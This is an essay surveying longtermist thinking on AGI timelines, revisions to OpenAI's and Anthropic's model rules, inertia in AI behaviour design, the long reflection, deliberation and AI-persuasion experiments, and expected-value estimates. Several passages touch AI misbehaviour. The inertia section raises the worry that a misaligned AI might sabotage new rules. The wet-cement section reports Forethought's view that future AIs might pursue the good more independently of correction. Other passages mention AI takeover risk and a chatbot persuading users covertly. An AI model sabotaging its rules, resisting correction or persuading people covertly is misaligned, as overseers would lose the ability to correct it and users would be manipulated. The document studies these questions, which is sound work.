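Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which MacAskill wrote with Mia Taylor, challenges the idea that, if the arrival of AGI will close the plastic period, it is best to concentrate on scenarios in which it arrives within a year or two. It compares how much good a given effort would do in worlds where AIs fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

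An improvement to future values matters only if AIs don't seize control first, and MacAskill and Taylor think a takeover is less likely if AGI comes later. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 30% if AGI arrives in 2027 and 10% if it arrives in 2045. The same improvement in how well things go without a takeover is then worth about 29% more in the 2045 case (0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29). MacAskill and Taylor tentatively conclude that work to improve the future has the most leverage if AGI is more than ten years away, while work to prevent a takeover has the most if AGI is two to ten years away.

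MacAskill and Taylor are unsure whether improving values would be easier in worlds where advanced AI arrives later. Reformers would have more time to learn what to aim for. But many people who worry about AI's long-run effects now work at or with the leading companies, and they would probably lose influence if governments took over or Chinese developers moved ahead. MacAskill and Taylor call their note rough, and say they could have ranked how well the future would go in each world differently if they had used a slightly different model or done the ranking on a different day.

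A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks that work aimed at an early arrival of AGI usually remains useful if AGI comes late, and that work aimed at a late arrival is less likely to be useful if it comes early. That is a good reason to start with the early scenarios, at least for work such as writing rules for AI, which a company can use now and revise later, but a weaker reason to put off slow work such as training researchers.

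The probability of each scenario also matters, and some prominent forecasts now have AGI arriving within a few years. In November 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%. A month earlier, The Free Press Journal had reported that his co-founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years.

### How AI companies have revised their rules

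Companies' documents on how their AI models should behave offer a small test of how changeable this period is. OpenAI's Model Spec has both firm rules and defaults that users or developers can change. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company usually aims for the document to describe the behaviour it wants up to three months ahead. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group from many departments approves the final version.

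OpenAI announced the second version of its Model Spec in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* and lists most later versions in its *Model Release Notes*. It explained the latest reorganisation in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 2024 | First version |
| February 2025 | Explicit commitment to intellectual freedom |
| September 2025 | A new top level of authority that no conversation can override; rules for AI agents that act in the world |
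| October 2025 | More guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on AI |
| December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 2026 | Clearer guidance on teenagers and on false premises; removal of advice written for older models |
| October 2026 | Reorganisation around five values |

That makes at least six revisions in about two and a half years, while the average democracy amends its constitution in about one year in four.

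The new version puts faithfulness to what people intend first. The other four values are avoiding harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and acting with care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its style rules and began calling the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". But the substance changed less than the layout. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority essentially the same. One exception is the rule about controlling an action's side effects, which users can now override. "Love humanity" and "be curious" no longer have their own sections, and Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity was never a matter of style.

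Anthropic's rules for Claude have changed more. *Claude's Constitution* (2023) contains 58 short principles drawn from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and rules DeepMind wrote for an earlier chatbot. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced them with a long essay. According to *Claude's new constitution* (2026), models need to understand the reasons for a rule to use good judgment in situations nobody anticipated.

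In 2023 several of the principles, including one inspired by DeepMind's rules, discouraged Claude from implying that it had feelings or cared about its own identity. In the new version Anthropic treats Claude's consciousness as an open question and expresses concern for its sense of self. So this part of DeepMind's influence on a rival's rules lasted less than three years.

Honesty and human control have lasted better. The 2023 principles favoured answers that were honest, showed little desire for power and left humans in charge. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Askell and Carlsmith still make honesty central and rank not undermining human oversight above every other priority. But they tie that ranking to the current period of AI development, when training is unreliable and people need to be able to correct mistakes. They also expect to revise the document in important ways.

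These histories suggest that companies change advice about tone and personality more readily than commitments to honesty and human control. They are weak evidence about persistence beyond three years. They also don't show that it mattered much who wrote the first drafts, since two rival companies reached similar commitments and might have done so with different authors.

### Four kinds of inertia

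Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* (May 2026) argues that today's rules could still influence much more powerful AIs, and describes four kinds of inertia.

Direct inertia occurs when behaviour passes from old models to new ones through training data, without anyone choosing it. Forethought thinks developers can usually train away a specific inherited behaviour, but might struggle to change a model's general attitudes quickly.

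Institutional inertia can make it harder for a company to change its AI's rules. Many departments have to agree on new rules, engineers have built their training methods around the old ones, and the people who wrote them may be proud of their work. Companies also know how the current rules work across billions of conversations, whereas a major change could have rare effects that nobody has seen.

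This inertia could matter most if AI progress suddenly became very fast. Suppose a model's intelligence doubled every week for ten weeks. It would end up about a thousand times as intelligent, perhaps with rules written for the original model. Managers under intense pressure might keep the old rules because they seemed safe, or because nobody thought to reconsider them. AI could help write better ones, but improvements in values are harder to measure than improvements in test scores. The managers might also worry that a misaligned AI would sabotage the new rules.

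User and developer inertia arises because people get used to how a model behaves. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to the old model's warmth and protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, so the protests delayed the change by about six months.

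Software may be harder to change than users' habits. Companies build products that rely on a model to refuse certain harmful requests. If a new model didn't refuse them, each company might have to add its own safeguards. Forethought compares this to web standards, which are hard to replace because so many programs rely on them. But this inertia affects only existing uses of AI, and the most important uses may not have begun.

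Norm-setting inertia comes from public expectations. If everyone knows that the main models don't favour their maker's chief executive or the party in power, a company that built in such a bias would probably face an outcry. Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?* recommends including traits that the public would defend like this. Once the rules become political, people may also resist harmless changes because they suspect the changes favour the other side. Forethought expects this inertia to protect good rules more often than bad ones. That seems right for impartiality but is less certain where the majority is prejudiced. For example, the public might be just as quick to defend a rule that digital minds have no interests.

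### Wet cement and how to prepare for change

Forethought advises companies to look for "wet cement" moments, when AI gains a new ability or role and no one has yet settled how it should behave. For example, AI agents are starting to deal with people other than their users. An agent that runs a vending machine might give a generous discount to anyone who asks nicely, or it might drive a hard bargain. Nobody has established how honest such agents should be, or whether they should give in to threats. Another example is an assistant that can see a user's room through a camera and infer things the user never told it. People may soon come to see the behavior of the first popular products as normal.

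Acting at these moments is more promising for reformers than trying to rewrite a company's rules in general, because there is no existing behaviour to overcome and habits may soon form around the first choice. For example, a moral campaigner could ask how an AI purchasing agent should treat information about animal suffering when its user hasn't mentioned animals.

Since nobody can identify all the right behaviours in advance, Forethought also recommends making important rules easier to change. A company could write alternative rules, collect the training data and tests needed for them, and try them on a small internal model. Forethought's main example of a rule that may need to change is corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. It thinks the best future may eventually need AIs that pursue the good more independently, but acknowledges that many people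 would disagree.

The same preparations could make good rules easier to remove. A company with a tested method for reducing corrigibility could use it too early, and a government that seized the company would have it ready to use. So it matters who has to approve a change. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, says it is far too early to make Anthropic's document hard to amend, but complains that it doesn't identify who is in charge of amending it. A good arrangement would let engineers prepare alternatives easily but require several independent groups to agree before anyone deployed them.

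### Whether the cement is setting

So far there is much better evidence that the first test is met than that the second is. Developers can change their models' behaviour. Anthropic replaced its whole approach in under three years, and even the users who loved GPT-4o could only postpone its retirement.

Competition also makes it harder for one company's choices to become permanent, because someone who dislikes one company's approach can use another's model. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026, and OpenAI still relies mostly on principles for action while Anthropic emphasises character. Mowshowitz thinks the October revision, if anything, widened the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. But competitors also copy one another, as Anthropic did with DeepMind's rules, so a popular default could spread across the industry even if no company could impose it.

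In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on what the technology can do. If they are right, courts, schools and governments may take decades to adapt, and there will be many more chances to correct early mistakes. Reformers would have less reason to rush, but any rule they won in 2026 would be more likely to disappear in a later revision. Slow institutions could still preserve a rule once they had adopted it, as the US Senate has preserved equal votes for each state.

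The case for an approaching deadline therefore depends much more on what future AI will make possible, such as very rapid progress or loyal AI armies, than on how hard today's rules are to change. It is reasonable to prepare on that basis, but not to assume that whatever a company writes this year will last.

If companies repeatedly tried to change a rule and gave up because their customers' software depended on it, that would suggest the changeable period was ending. So would engineers failing to remove an old trait even when they trained a new model from scratch. Other warning signs would be a fall in the number of leading developers, or a law that made one company's current rules compulsory for all of them. Fewer revisions alone wouldn't show that the period was ending, since people might be satisfied with the rules.

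Forecasters could also estimate every year how AIs will behave in 2050. If their uncertainty fell sharply after a particular decision, and stayed low when managers and governments changed, the decision probably closed off some alternatives. But they would also become more certain if they learned that every company was going to adopt the same rules anyway, so they should also say what they would have predicted if the decision had gone the other way.

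## Improving how future people reflect instead of fixing what they value

If nobody knows which of today's rules for AI are mistaken, it may be better to protect people's ability to correct them than to fight for any particular rule. MacAskill and Ord have argued for something similar on a much larger scale. In 2018 MacAskill imagined a "long reflection" in which perhaps ten billion people would spend 10,000 years debating what ultimately has value before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposed that humanity first reduce the risk of destroying itself to a very low level, then undertake the long reflection, and only then pursue its potential. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* lists suggested lengths from centuries to millions of years.

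### From the long reflection to viatopia

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by MacAskill, proposes a more general goal, a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one suggestion for what such a "viatopia" might look like. MacAskill compares it to the high ground that lost hikers look for when they don't know which way to go. He rejects detailed utopias because later generations have usually found them abhorrent. He also thinks it isn't enough to fix the most urgent problem and then the next. AI may bring many huge problems at once, and people will have to decide, for example, whether to speed it up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for thought.

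A note in the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. In MacAskill's earlier example, the future was worth 8% of the best feasible one, so a viatopia would be more than six times as good. But a viatopia may still be dangerous, because a society with a 50% chance of a best feasible future and a 50% chance of a worthless one would qualify.

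MacAskill's provisional list of what such a society needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and debates in which better arguments win over time. The society should also keep a wide variety of futures possible and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements, though it is hard to do both.

### Measures that keep questions open

The simplest measure is to give laws and treaties an expiry date. Forethought points out that calendar time may be the wrong way to set it. If AI did a century's worth of thinking in a decade, a twenty-year law would bind people through two centuries' worth of new arguments. The law could instead expire after the world's computers had done a certain amount of work. But then a company that owned most of those computers could make a law it disliked expire sooner.

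Governments could also delay irreversible decisions, such as who owns other star systems, or slow down AI progress so that many such decisions come later. To slow AI, the United States and China might agree to limit how many power stations each builds per year. Each could see whether the other was keeping the agreement, and could stop complying if it wasn't. Software improvements are much harder to observe, so an agreement to limit them would be easier to break.

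Correcting a mistake also requires someone who is free to point it out, as the early Quaker critics of slavery were. Forethought recommends building communication and planning tools that even a government with advanced AI would find hard to censor. It also suggests giving citizens superintelligent advisers to help them defend their share of power after their labour has lost its economic value.

### Whether AI could make reflection short

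MacAskill thinks superintelligence could do so much thinking that reflection might not take long in calendar time. Torges (2026) reports in *How long is the long reflection?* that people in the field now take seriously the idea that it might take only weeks or months. Torges thinks this idea confuses learning with becoming. Learning means forming more accurate beliefs about facts, which AI can speed up enormously. Becoming means changing what one values and how one makes decisions, which Torges argues nobody can do for someone else.

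Suppose an AI scans a woman's brain, simulates her reflecting for many lifetimes, and reports that she would come to value a crystalline structure above everything else. Hearing this doesn't make her care about crystals. A man who learns that he would eventually stop wanting revenge still wants it today. Different simulations might give different answers, and people would have to choose which to trust. They could hand the decision to an AI, but they would first have to decide whether it should follow their present values or the ones they would have later.

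How much this matters depends on how much of reflection consists of becoming rather than learning. Suppose that without AI, a civilisation would need 1,000 years to reflect properly, 900 for learning and 100 for becoming. If AI makes learning a thousand times faster and doesn't affect becoming, the whole process takes about 101 years. If becoming needs only one of the 1,000 years and learning needs the rest, the process takes about two years.

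Torges makes a good case that being told the result of reflection is different from going through it. The case that reflection must happen on a human timescale is weaker, because it assumes human brains. A digital copy of a person that ran a thousand times faster could live through forty years of experience in about two weeks. But this would change the copy's values, not the original person's, and the original would have to decide whether to follow the copy. People might also be content to defer, as patients defer to doctors. Torges would say they still had to choose to defer, but they could make that choice quickly.

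In a comment on Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord says he envisaged reflection happening before anyone built superintelligence, with the help of narrower and safer tools such as proof checkers. He thinks reflection should ideally take thousands of years. By his calculation, humanity could wait for up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of its potential future.

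### What people keep after deliberating

Experiments on deliberation last for hours or days, but some have followed people long enough to show which effects fade first. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports on "America in One Room", which brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The voters discussed 47 policy proposals in small groups and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. Many Republicans and Democrats had started at opposite extremes on 26 of the proposals. By Sunday the two parties had moved significantly closer on 20 of these, while a control group of 844 voters had hardly changed.

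Ten months later, most of that movement had disappeared, and participants' policy views were not clearly different from the control group's. Their feelings towards the other party had also mostly reverted within a year, according to the researchers' summary for PolicyEd. But participants were still more likely than the control group to think their political opinions were worth listening to, and to know which party controlled each house of Congress.

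Shortly before the 2020 election, participants also planned to vote for Joe Biden over Donald Trump by a margin of 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the control group. That is a surprisingly large difference for one weekend to make, and Fishkin and colleagues can explain only part of it. For example, they estimate that the leftward shift in policy views during the weekend raised the chance of voting for Biden by about two percentage points. It would be unwise to expect such a large effect from another event of this kind.

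People's interest in politics lasted longer than the views they formed in Dallas, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who would rather improve reflection than spread particular opinions. But this is evidence of only a year's persistence, during an election campaign that gave people plenty of reasons to stay interested.

A law can preserve a decision after the people who made it are no longer involved. In 2016 and 2017, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, a judge and 99 ordinary citizens, spent five weekends on abortion, which the constitution had effectively banned in nearly all cases since 1983. 64% of members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason. In a May 2018 referendum, 66% of voters approved removing the ban, and a law allowing abortion on request up to twelve weeks took effect in January 2019.

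That result has lasted for nearly eight years, but it is hard to say how much of it the assembly caused. Irish opinion had been growing more liberal for decades, and a referendum might have happened anyway. In 1983, 67% of voters had approved the ban, almost the same share as voted to remove it 35 years later. If the 1983 majority had been able to make its decision unamendable, the later majority could not have corrected it.

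### AI mediators and AI persuaders

Citizens' assemblies are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using AI to do some of the work. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in Britain. Participants, in groups of about five, each wrote down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The machine drafted statements that the whole group might support. The participants ranked the statements and criticised the winner, and the machine then revised it.

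In a test with 75 non-professional human mediators, participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. Discussion through the machine also raised agreement within groups by about eight points, on a scale where 0 is an even split and 100 is unanimity. Agreement didn't rise when people just read one another's opinions. In a virtual assembly of 200 people representative of the British population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit stayed the same.

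Tessler and colleagues surveyed participants immediately before and after the discussions, so their results can't show whether the agreement lasted. Most of the opinion changes from the weekend-long discussions in Dallas had faded within ten months, so there is little reason to expect longer-lasting changes from an hour online.

The design also shows how someone could capture a process like this. The machine writes many candidate statements, predicts how each participant would rank them, and holds a simulated election. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* explains that designers could weigh everyone's predicted satisfaction equally or consider only the most dissatisfied person. Whoever sets this rule can therefore influence what a group regards as its common ground without making an argument. The predictions may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English.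 In the experiment, the machine favoured minorities, giving their opinions a weight of 36% in the revised statements when they made up 29% of participants.

A newer trial had more modest results. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) had an AI guide people's reflection before they joined a group discussion. Afterwards, their views were no less extreme or certain than those of a control group. They felt slightly better prepared and more empathetic towards opponents than people who used a fixed version of the exercise, but they did not differ significantly from the control group on either measure.

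An AI that helps people reflect could also try to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up 2,782 people 5 to 10 months after a single conversation. The AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen to 14% of its original size, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen to 5% and was no longer detectable. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 60% of the effect was gone after one month, so AI persuasion seems to fade quickly at first and then much more slowly.

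Hidden persuasion may fade faster. In a pilot for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot argued that social media is good for mental health whenever the subject came up, without telling users it had instructions to do so. The effect was small while the instructions were active and had almost disappeared nine weeks after they ended.

These findings make it less likely that a company could permanently change people's values through a few conversations. They are weaker evidence about assistants that people use every day for decades, where dependence could be a bigger problem than persuasion. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who then worked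 without it did worse and gave up sooner than people who had never had it. If moral questions work the same way, an AI that gives people good answers could leave them less able to question its next answer.

### A rule that allows its own amendment

Preserving a procedure might seem to be a form of lock-in. A hypothetical world charter has three rules. The first makes every ordinary law expire after twenty years unless a majority renews it. The second forbids punishing anyone for arguing against a law. The third lets delegates change any part of the charter, including this rule, if two-thirds of them vote for the change twice, twenty years apart.

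Under this charter, a majority that passes a law wrongly denying rights to digital minds has to renew it every twenty years, against critics it can't silence. The procedure doesn't have to be permanent either, because people can relax the two-thirds requirement if it turns out to be too strict.

Suppose that one faction holds 60 of the 100 seats and wants to abolish expiry dates, but is seven votes short of the two-thirds it needs. The charter doesn't say who can be a delegate, so the faction passes an ordinary law that admits 25 new ones, all digital minds designed to agree with it. It now has 85 of 125 votes, or 68%. If it can keep those votes for twenty years, it can make its laws permanent. The drafters could have prevented this by requiring a two-thirds vote to admit new delegates too, but then anyone they had wrongly left out would need the support of two-thirds of the existing delegates.

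Requiring a second vote to abolish revision helps only if people change their minds between votes. Suppose a vote is held every twenty years, with a 1% chance each time that two-thirds of delegates want to abolish revision forever. If a single vote were enough, revision would last about 2,000 years on average. If a second vote were required and its result were independent of the first, revision would last about 200,000 years. But if half of these majorities survived until the second vote, the average would be only about 4,000 years.

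A society that keeps the power of revision can always give it up, but once it truly has, it can't vote to get it back. Openness therefore tends to disappear eventually unless the risk of losing it keeps falling. A further rule could protect the charter, but that rule would need protecting too. Ultimately, the protection has to come from people or AIs willing to defend the procedure when a powerful group wants to end it.

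So the proposal does lock in a procedure instead of values, at least in Finnveden and colleagues' sense, if the procedure lasts long enough. But a procedure lets people correct mistakes in their values, and it may not have to last forever. With the 4,000-year average above, the chance of losing the ability to revise values is about 2.5% over a century but 92% over 10,000 years. A fairly fragile procedure might be good enough if Torges is wrong and reflection takes months, but if reflection takes as long as MacAskill first suggested, the procedure would have to be far more durable than any constitution so far.

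One reader of MacAskill's essay suggested that society should never settle on a final answer and instead keep its options open indefinitely. This would avoid stopping too early, but the safeguards would have to work forever.

### The cost of keeping options open

Stocker (2020) objects in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that humanity would have to make many of its biggest decisions before reflection could begin. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, for example, and whether to have one is a question people should reflect on first. The best reply is that the early decisions should be as temporary as possible. That would work for an interim treaty, but not for a world government strong enough to refuse to dissolve itself, or for permanent changes to human nature.

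Stocker also doubts that there is a single answer. Athens and Sparta valued different things, and perhaps no society could have had the virtues of both. But people don't have to agree fully to benefit from reflection. They could still discover which of their disagreements come from factual mistakes, and handle the others by dividing resources or trading.

In a 2021 essay, Robin Hanson called the long reflection a crazy bad idea. He argued that a government able to hold back change everywhere would have to be very intrusive, and that people might come to like the arrangement and never end it. In the comments on Dai's essay, Ord replied that Hanson was attacking a straw man, because neither Ord nor MacAskill had proposed banning all new technology until people finish reflecting. They want to delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading across the galaxy.

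Ord's reply largely deals with the charge of stagnation, since medicine, art and most of politics could carry on as usual, but it doesn't remove the need for enforcement. Stocker points out that the first group to reach the stars might gain so much that breaking the agreement would be selfishly rational. Others would expect this and have even less reason to wait. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could stop them.

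Forethought is more hopeful about cooperation. It argues that AI could make everyone so rich that a guaranteed 80% of the total would be much better than an 80% chance of all of it, so most governments would prefer to share. This argument is convincing for leaders who want wealth or security, because there is a limit to how much they can use. It is less convincing for someone who wants to fill the universe with a particular religion, to whom 80% of the galaxies might be worth exactly as much as an 80% chance of all of them. Some enforcement would still be necessary against such people. The safest kind would restrict very few actions, such as launching probes to other stars, and leave people free to argue that the restrictions should end.

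Dai worries instead that humans aren't yet competent to reflect. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai argues that people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, don't realise how bad they are, care a great deal about status, and are easy to manipulate. An AI that faithfully served such people wouldn't be safe either. Dai therefore wants humanity to spend a long time correcting these flaws before building superintelligence. Dai's main reason for hope is that people seem to have made progress on them over a very long period, though nobody quite understands how.

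Ord agrees with most of Dai's argument and sees self-correction as part of the long reflection, but he would reduce the most urgent risks first and then take time to think. Dai doubts that humanity can be secure until it has mostly corrected itself, because overconfident people might end the reflection early or let it go badly wrong. Ord replies that he expects such problems to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

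Ord is optimistic because of the moral progress of the past few thousand years, which happened without any formal plan. One commenter on Dai's essay suggests that this progress happened because machines made slavery less useful and cameras made cruelty more embarrassing, and that most people still pay for animal mistreatment they don't have to see. If that is even partly true, giving people more time to reflect won't be enough. Whoever designs the process will also have to make sure that somebody speaks for those who can't take part.

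## What expert estimates imply about the value of lasting but impermanent effects

A campaigner who wins digital minds a voice in such a process can't know whether the arrangement will last thirty years or a million. To decide whether it is worth winning, she needs rough estimates of how long its effects might last and how likely the longest-lasting ones are. The main published estimates are mostly guesses from a small community of longtermists and effective altruists.

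### How much this century might settle

MacAskill gives the most directly relevant estimate, that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, and each is equally likely today. If the variance fell by a third by 2100, the chance of an excellent future would then be either about 79% or about 21%. That would be a huge shift for one century, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

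In Forethought's essay on persistent path dependence, MacAskill cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave AGI (on one definition) a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. He also thinks it more likely than not that advanced AI would cause explosive growth in technology and industry. In his view, one country or alliance would then probably become far more powerful than the rest, and leaders who expected to live indefinitely would have a selfish reason to keep their power. He doesn't calculate his one-third estimate from these claims, and someone who accepted all of them could reasonably estimate a tenth or a half instead.

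The estimate also concerns how much events will matter, not how much a reformer can change them. For example, a war between two AI powers could settle a great deal even if campaigners had no influence over the result.

### What the Forum's voters were judging

During the Effective Altruism Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), held from 17 to 23 March, users voted on how far they agreed that extra effort does more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" than by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". Extra effort meant effort from the next talented person or funder with no existing preference.

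The organiser's wrap-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote as an image and gives no totals in its text. The main discussion thread drew 175 comments and the symposium with MacAskill drew 154. One person often left several comments, so these counts are a poor measure of turnout, and the reasons people gave are more useful.

In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), many of those who favoured work on preventing extinction doubted that anyone could improve good futures instead. One user, Buck, thought such improvements were probably more important but much less tractable. Another, Mjreard, thought extinction might be the only thing whose effects would endure through much of the future. Tremlett, who ran the event, shared the doubt about tractability. He was also uneasy about shaping the future beyond making sure it exists, since visions he would have accepted a century ago would probably seem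 bad to him now. But zdgroff suspected that improving the future was not much less tractable than preventing extinction, and suggested work on digital minds and democratic institutions.

Voters also interpreted the question differently. A footnote defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, so if an AI killed every human and built its own civilisation, that would count as survival. William Kiely ignored the footnote when voting. Owen Cotton-Barratt followed it and voted against the statement, although he thinks existential risk from AI deserves the most attention. Two people with the same priorities could therefore have voted on opposite sides. Another user, jackva, objected that few projects differ predictably in this respect.

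Even an exact tally would describe only the forum readers who chose to vote. In *Propose a debate topic*, the organiser later remarked that the Forum's community shares some opinions that are weird by the general population's standards. The organiser also advised users to suggest statements that would split the Forum. A close result would partly reflect the choice of a divisive statement.

### When ordinary persistence is enough

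Suppose a reform produces a yearly benefit that fades by 0.1% a year. Over a million years, it is worth about 1,000 years of the initial benefit. A second reform has a 1% chance of producing that initial benefit every year for the whole million years, and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected value is 10,000 years of the benefit, ten times as much as the first.

An effect that fades at a yearly rate r is as valuable as one with a 1/(rT) chance of lasting throughout the future, where T is the number of years in the future. If r is 0.1% and T is a million, that chance is one in 1,000.

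A real reform might fade at an ordinary rate, or it might last. The table shows what share of its expected value comes from the chance that it lasts a million years.

| Fading per year | Value if it fades | 1-in-a-million chance of lasting | 1-in-10,000 chance | 1-in-100 chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 0.01% | 1% | 50% |

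The German and Peruvian evidence suggested that effects fade by 0.2% to 0.6% a year, which makes an effect worth as much as 170 to 500 years at full strength. The chance that it lasts for the whole period accounts for most of its value once that chance exceeds roughly one in 2,000 to one in 6,000. Anyone who puts the chance at 1% is relying on it for almost all of the value, even if they cite a lot of evidence about past centuries.

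She might reach 1% by supposing a one-in-three chance that something this century permanently settles how people treat animals, and a 3% chance that her campaign changes the outcome. MacAskill's arguments give some support for the first number, but the second depends on her campaign, and the estimate of variance provides no evidence about it.

The length of the future matters just as much. A reform whose effect fades by 0.1% a year is worth about 1,000 years of its full effect. A one-in-a-million chance of lasting throughout the future is worth the same if the future is a billion years long. If the future is only 10,000 years long, a 1% chance is worth 100 years, a tenth as much as the fading reform.

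The effect might also be bad. If the good and bad versions would be equally large, a 30% chance that the effect is bad reduces its expected value by 60%, and a 50% chance reduces it to zero. This wouldn't change the comparison if the risk were the same for both kinds of effect, but it is probably higher for the permanent one, because people know less about what would be good in 500,000 years. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the fading effect is harmful, which leaves it worth 900 years. The 1% chance of permanence is worth no more than that if its risk of harm is about 45%. At 55%, it is worth minus 1,000 years, and a reform that would probably do good for centuries has a slightly negative expected value overall.

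Whether ordinary persistence is enough depends on what else the money could do. A reform worth 170 to 500 years of its annual benefit is 8 to 25 times as valuable as a project that does as much good each year but lasts only twenty years. That is reason to prefer the reform even without considering the very distant future.

If civilisation would otherwise last a million years at constant value, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth one year of civilisation. A reform that made civilisation 0.1% better at first and faded by 0.1% a year would be worth the same. But if civilisation would last a billion years, the same reduction in extinction risk is worth a thousand times as much, while the fading reform is worth no more than before. Work on values can then match it only if the effects have some chance of lasting extremely long.

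### The dispute over tractability

In *The basic case for better futures*, a supplement to Forethought's series, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) compare work on Surviving and Flourishing by how much there is to gain (scale), how little others are doing (neglectedness) and how much progress extra effort would produce (tractability). They put the scale of the Flourishing problem at around 100 times that of the Surviving problem. The ratio is very sensitive to its inputs. It is 1.9 if the chance of survival is 65% and the future is worth 50% of the best feasible one, but 9,801 if those figures are 99% and 1%.

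They guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable, and say that these roughly cancel. Taken literally, their figures imply that extra work on Flourishing is 10 to 1,000 times as valuable. They conclude only that it is at least a comparable priority, which seems wise because the figures are so rough.

They say that if the case for Flourishing fails, it probably fails on tractability. A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic or pay for alignment research, but rights for AIs and rules for space usually require laws or treaties. Some people will also resist, for instance because giving AIs rights would cost them money. A new field takes years to build, so the work may come too late if AGI arrives within about three years.

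They are optimistic partly because of a general argument about returns. If doubling the resources for a typical problem solves 10% of it, then doubling them for a problem ten times less tractable would solve 1%, and solving 10% would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. They think problems that seem tractable at all usually differ in tractability by no more than a hundredfold, and that hopeless ones, like building a perpetual motion machine, are impossible or offer no plan of attack. They give more weight to experience than to this argument. A decade ago they were very sceptical about work on AI takeover, which had almost nowhere to donate or apply for a job. The field now has dozens of organisations.

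That record is good evidence that a speculative field can grow and find useful things to do, but much weaker evidence that its effects will last, because the field is so young. A reform that soon fades barely raises Flourishing, so the tractability estimate should already account for the difficulty of making effects last. But MacAskill and Trammell don't include fading among the obstacles they list for that estimate. If their penalty of 10 to 100 leaves it out, and a typical improvement is worth only a thousandth of what it would be if it lasted, the advantage of 10 to 1,000 shrinks to between 0.01 and 1.

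David Manheim raises a broader objection in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* (2025). He argues that the likely sources of existential risk are well known, and that people have at least some ways to reduce them, if only by not creating them. The futures that might follow survival, however, are open-ended and poorly explored, and no single factor determines their value. He expects most interventions to help in some plausible futures and do harm in others, and he thinks nobody can say which of those futures are more likely.

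In the replies, Nick Laing listed abolition, women's suffrage, the ban on poison gas and cage-free campaigns as deliberate, successful attempts to improve the future. All worked by changing laws or norms at the time, and he struggled to see how anything less concrete would succeed. His examples show that reformers can improve the next century or two. Manheim could accept that and still doubt that anyone can influence the next million years.

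Tyler John and Derek Shiller argued that technology will remove the old obstacles. John's version relies on powerful AIs whose goals people understand and can predict. Manheim replied that building such AIs is the alignment problem, which most people already count as work on existential risk, and that without much more progress on it, powerful agents with simple goals would almost certainly be a disaster. This is a good reply to anyone who treats stable AI goals as an easy route to influence. But it also blurs the line between reducing existential risk and improving future values, since the people who solve alignment will have to decide what the AIs are aligned with.

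Manheim's confidence about extinction is also open to doubt. Nuño Sempere pointed out that the academic review Manheim cites describes causes of extinction that have been either very improbable or unprecedented, so they are deeply uncertain too. The difference in tractability is probably real but smaller than Manheim suggests, at least for AI, where the same work often serves both aims.

### Small chances of enormous stakes

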